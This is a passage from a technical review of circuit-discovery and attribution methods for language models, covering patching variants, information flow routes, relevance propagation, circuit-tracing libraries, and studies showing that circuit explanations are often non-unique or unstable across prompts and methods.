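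The original method failed on agreement because it missed a connection the task needs, the one from the token vectors to the first feed-forward block. It also picked many attention heads without any incoming connection. The team removed these heads because they receive only contrast activations, and at 100 and 200 connections nothing was left.

The result on categories is less clearly a success. The averaged method with KL divergence found circuits that beat those from real patching, but perhaps by leaving out components that work against the right answer, which would make the circuits incomplete.

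The reason averaging works is also unclear. The new scores correlated more strongly with real patching effects, above 0.8 on every task, but their errors were not consistently smaller. They ranked connections more accurately only among roughly the top 50, which seems to be enough to find the essential ones. Both methods average over a sample of prompts, so their scores also have sampling error.

### Why overlap can mislead

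Before this study, researchers often judged an automatic method by how much its circuits overlapped with ones that people had found by hand. A common measure is intersection over union, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It counts every part equally, so a circuit that lacks only one of the correct circuit's 100 connections still scores 0.99, even if that connection is essential and the circuit may fail completely without it.

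Hanna and colleagues looked for the same problem across tasks by running one task's circuit on another. The circuits for categories and capitals had a component overlap of 0.58. The categories circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference. The circuits for two versions of greater-than, one about prices and one about number sequences, had a similar overlap of 0.64, yet each did well on the other's task.

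Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. For pairs between these extremes, overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

### Is there a language circuit?

The answer to a question from neuroscience depends on which of these two measures is used. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network, which responds to words and grammar but not to reasoning or music. Mahowald and colleagues proposed a matching division for language models, between formal abilities (getting the form of language right) and functional ones (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story).

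In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for separate formal and functional mechanisms in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 2B. One formal task used invented words, as in "First, there was one trult. Now there are two", where the answer is "trults". The functional tasks included greater-than, capitals, and remembering which object is in which box. For each task, the team used averaged gradients to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

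| Pair of tasks | Median overlap of connections | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Formal circuits overlap with one another barely more than they do with functional circuits, so by this measure there is no language network. The components shared by all the circuits are mostly a chain of feed-forward blocks running through the whole model. Excluding this chain lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

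Cross-task faithfulness, which the researchers prefer because it gives more weight to parts with larger effects, gives some support for a division. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate group. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. But the median faithfulness between formal tasks was 0.11, so a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task. The same circuits tend to help with the formal tasks, but this is a much weaker similarity than sharing a mechanism.

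### Two readings of one sentence

Circuit researchers had already taken much of their test material from linguistics. Contrast prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" are minimal pairs, which differ in a single respect. Psycholinguists also had competing theories about what happens in a reader's mind, which researchers could now test in a model.

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure. After "After the politician signed the bill", most people read "the bill" as the object of "signed" and expect a comma. If the next word is "was", "the bill" is instead the subject of a new clause. Theories differ on whether readers keep both structures in mind, and on whether they repair the wrong one or start again.

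Attention heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Hanna and Mueller followed *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) and built their circuits from sparse-autoencoder features. They labelled 65 important features in Pythia-70M for sentences like the one about the politician, and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". Most features in the early layers detected single words, such as "the". Later ones detected subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Some had no clear meaning or reacted to words that should not affect the sentence's structure.

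Neither circuit has a faithfulness near 1, so neither fully explains the model. The evidence for the labels comes from an intervention on the politician sentences. The researchers switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end of the clause to "signed". Pythia then preferred "was" to a comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

Features for both structures were active at the same time, and a separate probe for sentence structure also assigned some probability to each. These results favour theories in which both readings stay available, but they do not show that the two compete within the model.

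To study repair, the two researchers asked Gemma-2 2B questions about complete sentences. For example, the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled" is no. Gemma answered 71% to 83% of such questions correctly, but the features behind its answers overlapped by at most 0.2% with those it had used while reading, and changing the earlier features had little effect on the answers. Many of the features behind the answers simply made "Yes" more likely. Gemma neither repaired its first structure nor built a new one, so its behaviour fits neither theory of how people process these sentences.

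### Circuits for a single prompt

Labelling features and tracing connections by hand takes a lot of work. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library that automates most of the tracing. Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as fellows at Anthropic, which announced it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The library implements a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic.

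The library replaces each feed-forward block with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that uses sparse features to predict the block's output from its input. It then fixes the attention weights and normalisation at their values for the prompt. This makes the input to each feature a linear function of the earlier features and the token vectors, so the library can calculate every direct effect exactly. It needs a single prompt, with no contrast prompt, and works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

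In one demonstration, Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains features for Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". The team reversed and amplified the Texas features and strongly activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

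Because attention is held fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended to a particular word. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Hanna and colleagues also note that no one yet knows how to combine graphs for single prompts into an account of a whole task. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes methods easier to compare by offering thirteen circuit-finding algorithms in one library with a common set of tests.

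*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining why an attention head attends to a given word. The method splits the outputs of earlier components into simple signals and removes the most influential ones until the head stops attending to that word. The removed signals serve as the explanation. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, the resulting circuits averaged 81 connections, compared with 594 for the method's previous version. On the indirect object task, the circuits fell into distinct groups, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The same head could receive different signals in different groups, which a list of components would not show.

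### When one circuit hides several

If circuits vary between prompts, averaging scores over a task may merge mechanisms that are separate in the model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this by mixing two tasks, addition and remembering the contents of boxes. They used the Amsterdam method with averaged gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of connections.

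| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is highly faithful on both tasks, but 98% of its connections come from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

The team then varied the prompts within a task, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones or asking about a different box. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93, which fell to 0.27 for questions about the eighth. Overlap was again a poor predictor of transfer,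 with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits. They score every connection for each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. The method separated different tasks cleanly and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs without any transfer, though only four of those pairs produced circuits that clearly specialised in different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

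## Information flow routes and relevance propagation

Activation patching and edge attribution patching depend on a contrast prompt, so they work best on sentences with a fixed pattern. Attribution methods can score the components behind any prediction without a contrast prompt. Ferrando and Voita built circuits from the Barcelona group's ALTI scores, while researchers in Berlin adapted relevance propagation, a method first developed for image classifiers.

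### Tracing a prediction back to the input

Information flow routes represent one run of a transformer as a graph. Every token position has two nodes per layer, one for its vector after the attention block and one for its vector after the feed-forward block. The edges are the vectors that the model adds up to produce each node. After a feed-forward block there are only two, the block's output and the old vector that the residual connection carries forward. After an attention block there are many more, because the sum has a separate term for every head $h$ and every token $j$:

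$$x^{A}_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, x_j L\, W^h_V W^h_O$$

Here $L$ stands for layer normalisation, treated as a fixed matrix. At the last position of a ten-token text, GPT-2 small's 12 heads produce 120 such terms in each layer. Each term gets an ALTI score for how close it is to the whole sum, and the scores add up to 1. The algorithm then works from the top down:

1. Start from the final vector at the last position.
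2. Score every vector in the sum that produced it.
3. Keep the edges that score above a threshold $\tau$, which was between 0.01 and 0.04 in the experiments.
4. Move to the nodes at the lower ends of those edges and repeat until the input.

The table shows an invented example for the text "Boys run", with two layers, two heads and a threshold of 0.1.

| Vector at "run" | Importance of each part | Parts kept |
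|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | Old vector 0.70, feed-forward block 0.30 | Both |
| After attention in layer 2 | Old vector 0.78, "Boys" through head 1 0.14, "Boys" through head 2 0.04, "run" through each head 0.02 | Old vector, "Boys" through head 1 |
| After layer 1 | Old vector 0.60, feed-forward block 0.40 | Both |
| After attention in layer 1 | Old vector 0.80, "Boys" through each head 0.06, "run" through each head 0.04 | Old vector |

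The search also continues down the position of "Boys", which can attend only to itself. In the finished graph, information about "Boys" reaches "run" in layer 2, through head 1. In layer 1, "Boys" contributes 0.12 in total, which is above the threshold, but it is filtered out because that total is split between two heads and each head's contribution is below the threshold. Ferrando and Voita filter the heads separately before adding up their contributions, though they noticed no significant difference when they added first and then filtered.

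Each score measures an edge's share of the next node, not of the prediction. ALTI multiplies such shares across layers, but the information flow routes method does not, so it can keep a long chain of weak edges even if almost nothing passes along the whole chain. The search also starts from the final vector rather than the score of a particular word, so the graph for "Mary" in the indirect object task would be the same as the graph for "John".

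### Comparison with patched circuits

Ferrando and Voita tested the method on GPT-2 small with the two tasks whose circuits were best known, indirect objects and greater-than. For each attention head, they counted how often at least one of its edges appeared in the routes. The heads that patching had identified were among the most frequent in both tasks. Several heads outside the published circuits also appeared in almost every graph.

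These extra heads disappeared when the researchers subtracted the frequencies for contrast prompts with three different names. The heads work the same way whether or not a name repeats, so patching cancels them out. Some previous-token heads, which copy information from the preceding token, were also equally active in both kinds of prompt, even though they belong to the published indirect object circuit.

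The method needs one ordinary run of the model per prompt. It took 5 seconds for 50 indirect object prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, the automated version of activation patching. The ACDC time comes from its own paper rather than a new run on the same machine, so "about 100 times faster" is a rough estimate.

For the greater-than task, the Amsterdam team made contrast prompts by changing the start year to one ending in 01. The heads that carry the start year were about as active on these prompts as on the normal ones, so the comparison did not single them out. The heads were less active when the start year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita explain that a model still has to compare numbers after 01, because 00 would be wrong. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the choice of contrast prompt.

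They also see a contradiction with the Amsterdam circuit, but information flow routes measure how much a head contributes, while patching tests the effect of replacing that contribution. A head that copies "32" from one prompt and "01" from the other is equally active in both, yet swapping its output changes which years the model favours. The heads may also be less active with 00 because GPT-2 normally reads a year like 1700 as a single token, which may have left them no familiar two-digit token to copy.

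### Common and specialised heads in Llama 2

Because finding the routes doesn't require templates, Ferrando and Voita could apply the same scores to ordinary text. They ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from the web and recorded the importance of every head and feed-forward block at each token. They drew a map that places tokens close together if the model processed them with similar components.

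Function words such as articles and prepositions formed separate clusters by part of speech. Nouns, verbs and other content words mostly fell into one large cluster. The patterns depended more on the current token's part of speech than on the next token's. They also differed sharply between the first piece of a word and later pieces, and similarly between the first digit of a number and later digits.

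Part of this difference comes from subword-merging heads, which bring information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones. A head counted as subword-merging if more than half of its influence came from earlier pieces of the same word in at least 70% of cases, and if it had almost no influence at the first piece. These heads are in the lower layers and are among the most important there. Previous-token heads are nearly always the most important in their layers.

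In one cluster, 823 of 826 cases were the first full stop in a text. In most layers, the attention and feed-forward blocks added almost nothing to its vector, and later tokens attended to it much as they do to the start-of-text marker. This happened even when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

The researchers also compared web text with code, arithmetic and sentences in Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on web text, and code and non-English text relied on still other heads. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were active for only one of them. Some heads were specific to non-English text in general, but none were specific to a single language, perhaps because Llama 2 was trained on too little text in each.

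Ferrando and Voita examined what such heads write into the residual stream by splitting the matrix $W^h_V W^h_O$ into its main directions and applying the output layer to each. One code head in layer 17 has separate directions for Apple software, Java and Android. This evidence comes from the model's weights alone, so it is independent of the importance scores. It fits the idea that the head specialises in code, but nobody removed it to check whether Llama 2 became worse at programming.

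### Closeness to a sum and causal effect

The main objection to information flow routes is that a vector's closeness to the sum doesn't measure its causal effect. Suppose a head adds (0, 1) to an old vector of (10, 0), which gives (10, 1). The ALTI scores are 0.91 for the old vector and 0.09 for the head. If the choice between "greets" and "greet" depends only on the second number, the head alone decides the verb, but a threshold of 0.1 would leave it out of the routes.

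The opposite mistake is also possible, since a large vector can dominate the sum without affecting any later choice. Ferrando and Voita regard the lack of interventions as an advantage because it avoids self-repair. But without interventions, the method cannot show that the components it finds are necessary to the model.

Later researchers have often combined information flow routes with patching. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, applied both to the indirect object task in English and Chinese, using the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. They found that the routes tend to contain "more generic components and larger circuits". How often each head appeared in the routes correlated at 0.72 between the two languages. However, the correlation between the English version and an unrelated English task about verb tense was 0.48, so much of the overlap probably comes from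 heads the model uses for almost everything. Path patching confirmed that heads with the same functions served both languages.

Researchers could not use patching for the tense task in Chinese, because Chinese verbs do not change between present and past and so provide no matching contrast. With information flow routes alone, they still found that in Qwen2-0.5B a head that copies the verb was active in both languages, while a head that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English.

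At LMU Munich, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, applied information flow routes to 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model, where patching would have taken a lot of compute. The prompts tested facts such as the capital of Canada. Between the first snapshot and the finished model, the number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most of the heads active at the first snapshot contributed to all kinds of tokens, and the number of these rose from 94 to 233. Heads active only for the answers to one type of question rose from 8 to 78, and heads active only for particular facts rose from 11 to 99.

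The heads for particular facts also changed the most. Only about a fifth of those found in either the last intermediate snapshot or the finished model appeared in both. But more than two thirds of the training took place between these two points, and some of the turnover may be noise because a single fact was enough to give a head this label.

Choosing a threshold is a problem for other attribution methods too. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies transformers that find formulas to fit data, and reports that scoring heads by their direct effect on the output gave larger circuits than patching did, with no principled cutoff. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) adds the missing intervention by breaking the routes it extracts from the attention in a single run and comparing the damage with that from breaking random routes. Breaking the extracted routes did more damage on the indirect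 object task and on copying repeated sequences, although the routes explained only part of the behaviour.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score of a chosen word and passes it back through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, the rule is

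$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ji}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small amounts that go to the bias terms. Voita, Titov and others had already used LRP to score the heads of translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019).

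Attention complicates relevance propagation because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. An earlier version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers treated the weights as constants, so it assigned all the relevance to the values and none to the queries and keys that determine the weights. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) split the relevance equally between the two factors. This split is the Shapley value for a product, which averages each factor's contribution over both orders of adding them. The product is zero until both factors are present, so the factor added second gets all the credit, and each is second in one of the two orders.

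The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax function. With scores $x_i$ going in, weights $s_i$ coming out and relevance $R'_i$ on those weights, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Suppose two attention scores, 1.1 and 0, produce softmax weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the first weight has a relevance of 0.4 while the second has none. Under AttnLRP, the first score receives 1.1 × (0.4 − 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.11 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.29 goes to a bias that the researchers consider part of softmax, because softmax spreads attention evenly even when all the scores are zero. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged.

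To test the scores, the Berlin team replaced the most relevant tokens first, then repeated the test starting with the least relevant. The first two columns below give the area between the two curves for Llama 2 7B, where a larger area is better. The other two show how often the top-scoring token was part of the correct answer in a reading test.

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Reading, Mixtral 8x7B | Reading, Flan-T5-XL |
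|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP scores best or ties for best in every column. But the reading tests measure plausibility, and the first two tests have a known weakness, since text with replaced tokens is unlike normal input. AttnLRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, while methods that change one token at a time need a separate run for each token.

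The backward pass also gives every neuron a score. Phi-1.5 supplied "Arctic" to complete a sentence about where the ice bear lives, and AttnLRP picked out a neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that changing the neurons can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the "cold" neuron contributed to "Arctic", because the researchers made both changes at once.

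### Barcelona's and Berlin's scores on the same sentences

The two groups' methods both originate in the idea of treating parts of the network as linear. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared them on subject-verb agreement in natural sentences. The Barcelona method in the comparison was ALTI-Logit, a later version of ALTI that explains the score of a particular word. The table shows the average reciprocal rank of the subject, which is 1 if the subject always has the highest score and 0.5 if it always comes second.

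| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Random scores | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama 3, but Arras and colleagues could not explain why. One clue is that in sample sentences for Llama 3, ALTI-Logit also gave high scores to the marker that opens the text. When that marker ranks first, the subject can score at most 0.5.

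The Berlin team also found a mistake in Barcelona's original evaluation, which counted the first subject in each sentence as correct even when it belonged to another verb. The mistake lowered the score of Barcelona's own method, ALTI-Logit, to about 0.60 on GPT-2 small.

The comparison assumes that a model relies on the subject whenever it chooses the right verb. This may not always be true, since the Amsterdam LSTM often chose singular verbs by default. Another problem, raised in *Revisiting LRP*, is that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore the encoding of word order, so they lose the share of relevance that belongs to a token's position.

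### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought LRP into circuit research. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's output, from $z$ to $z'$, by a gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that LRP uses to pass relevance back to the component:

$$(z' - z)^\top \rho$$

The difference is easiest to see in the activation function in a feed-forward block. GPT-2 uses GELU, which turns an input of −0.75 into −0.17 and has a gradient close to zero at that point. If patching changes the input to 0, the output rises by 0.17, but attribution patching predicts almost no change. RelP uses the ratio of output to input, 0.17 / 0.75 = 0.227, instead of the gradient, and predicts the actual rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17.

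RelP's estimate is exact here only because the new input is 0. If patching changed the input to 1, the output would rise by 1.01, but RelP would predict a rise of 0.40 and attribution patching would still predict almost none. Like attribution patching, RelP is a linear approximation, so researchers have to test its accuracy in experiments.

The Berlin team used 100 pairs of indirect object prompts and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the results of real activation patching. In each cell, the first figure is for attribution patching and the second for RelP.

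| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP needs no more runs than attribution patching and did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. RelP was weakest on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, which is a reason for caution because approximations that save compute are most useful for large models.

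Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The two methods found about equally faithful circuits, but integrated gradients required calculating the gradient at ten steps. About 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

### Neurons, tasks and disagreement between methods

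An American team, Arora, Wu and colleagues, got much better results from single neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They applied RelP to Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 neurons reproduced its subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. Much of the improvement came from using the neurons inside each feed-forward block, before the second matrix mixes them, whereas earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the block's output. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

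The researchers then traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. The researchers did not have to train transcoders or sparse autoencoders for any of this.

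But RelP and Amsterdam's averaged gradients find different circuits. Li and Subramani (2026) used both methods on six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the two methods' results for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits that averaged gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the method affected the result more than the task did.

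These circuits were not specific to their tasks either. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were found with averaged gradients, and by 5.4 points more when they were found with RelP. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. The generic heads that the Barcelona method found may therefore be a real feature of these models and not only a fault of the method.

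Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for averaged gradients and 26.8 for RelP. However, they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt. The small agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 may have been easier to find because the sentences used to find it all followed a few templates.

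*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also uses RelP to find neurons for number agreement, but treats the scores only as a "hypothesis generator". This is a sensible use for information flow routes too, since a quick method can narrow thousands of components to a few worth testing by intervention.

### From a generated word to its context

In Groningen, Gabriele Sarti, Arianna Bisazza and their colleagues studied which earlier words lead a language model to write the next one. In 2023 they released Inseq, an open library for attributing generated text to the words before it. Most attribution tools of the time were designed for classifiers with a single output, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token. Inseq therefore calculates a separate set of scores at each step, for both the prompt and the words already written. It offers gradient, attention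 and perturbation methods through the same interface, and can also be used to explain why the model produced one word rather than another.

Attributing every word of a long answer to every word of a long prompt produces too many scores to read, and most of the answer's words don't depend on the context. PECoRe, which the group developed with Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg, first looks for the words that do. They designed it for translation models that receive the preceding sentences as context.

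Suppose a model translates "It broke" into French after the sentence "The chair was old". The French word for "chair" is feminine, so "it" should become "elle". PECoRe compares the model's predictions for each word with and without the context, while keeping the previously translated words the same. If "elle" has a probability of 0.8 and "il" 0.2 with the context, but 0.1 and 0.9 without it, the KL divergence is about 2 bits. PECoRe treats a word as context-dependent if its divergence is high enough.

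In the second step, PECoRe finds the word the model would have chosen without the context, here "il", and attributes the difference between "elle" and "il" to the context words. If the method works, "chair" gets the highest score. PECoRe then lists pairs, each linking a generated word to a context word, which researchers can compare with links that people have marked.

The Barcelona and Groningen groups collaborated on a 2024 primer by Ferrando, Sarti, Bisazza and Costa-jussà. It describes input attribution, patching and circuits in one notation, in which each head's output is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. This makes it easier to see that ALTI, information flow routes and direct scores for components all start from the same sum but measure its parts differently.

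PECoRe's first step intervenes by removing the context, which shows that the model's prediction depends on that context. The second step usually relies on gradients and has the same weaknesses as other gradient methods. Replacing "chair" with "armchair", which is masculine in French, would check the second step directly by showing whether "elle" becomes "il".

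## Whether a circuit explanation is unique

RelP and averaged gradients often find different circuits for the same task. One may be wrong, but both might also pass every test researchers apply. Méloux, Portet and colleagues in Grenoble looked for such cases in networks small enough to search completely (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

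Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right output. It then listed every way to interpret their neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. The algorithm-first search started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A neuron passed if patching it, which means copying in its activation from another input, changed the network's output exactly as the formula predicted for the matching variable.

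The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

In a second network of the same size, one circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer and 24 valid interpretations. Two of these differ only in the last step. In both, the first layer computes P ("the inputs are not both 1") and Q ("neither input is 1"), and the second layer computes R ("if P, then Q") and S ("P or Q").

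| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | Algorithm 1: not R | Algorithm 2: S and not R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms have the truth table of XOR, but the first ignores S and the second uses it. Their outputs differ only when R and S are both 0, which never happens on a normal input. Patching can create that case. If researchers run the network on 1, 1 and copy in the activation for R from 0, 1, algorithm 1 predicts an output of 1 and algorithm 2 predicts 0, so the network can match at most one of them.

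The algorithm-first search includes patches of this kind, which removed most of the candidate explanations but left more than one. In this second network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed, with 12 matches in total, while the circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations. Two of the four formulas are the other two with some 0s and 1s relabelled, which leaves two distinct formulas. One combines two first-layer values directly, while the other computes XOR in the second layer and then adds a redundant step.

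The circuit counts also overstate the number of distinct competing explanations. The team did not require circuits to be minimal, so adding one harmless connection to a working circuit produces another circuit in the count.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

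It is unclear what this implies for language models, which are much larger but also perform far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues took a step toward language models by studying a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Researchers usually report one, found with one method on one set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuit found depends on the prompts and settings. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object, greater-than and agreement tasks, mostly using averaged gradients to find the circuits.

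The variation starts with the measured effects of single connections. When the team patched connections one by one in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its average effect. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Circuit-finding methods average these effects across prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages, so a small change in the prompts can add a connection to the circuit or remove one.

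To test this, the team made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They found a circuit for each dataset and compared the circuits by intersection over union. Two circuits of ten connections that share five would score 5/15, or 0.33.

| Task | Model | Average overlap | Inputs where circuit and full model disagree |
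|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |

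The greater-than results are the best evidence of rival circuits. The circuits for that task agree with Llama on about four fifths of inputs, but two of similar size typically share only about 50% to 60% of their connections. On the other two tasks, the Llama circuits get most inputs wrong, so low overlap there shows that the method failed, not that Llama contains many equally good circuits.

Entirely new datasets gave more stable circuits than resampled ones, with an average overlap of 0.79 versus 0.56. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust. But new prompts also add sampling noise, so the two conditions probably differed in some other way. For example, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits for indirect objects differed from the full model on 15% of inputs with new datasets and 66% with resampled ones.

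The circuit also depended on the method's settings. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of averaged gradients summed the scores and replaced activations with their means, which gave a circuit of 28 connections. Another took the median score and used activations from contrast prompts instead, which gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, as did four of the other five versions tested. Either many different circuits work about equally well, or this measure hardly depends on which connections a circuit contains.

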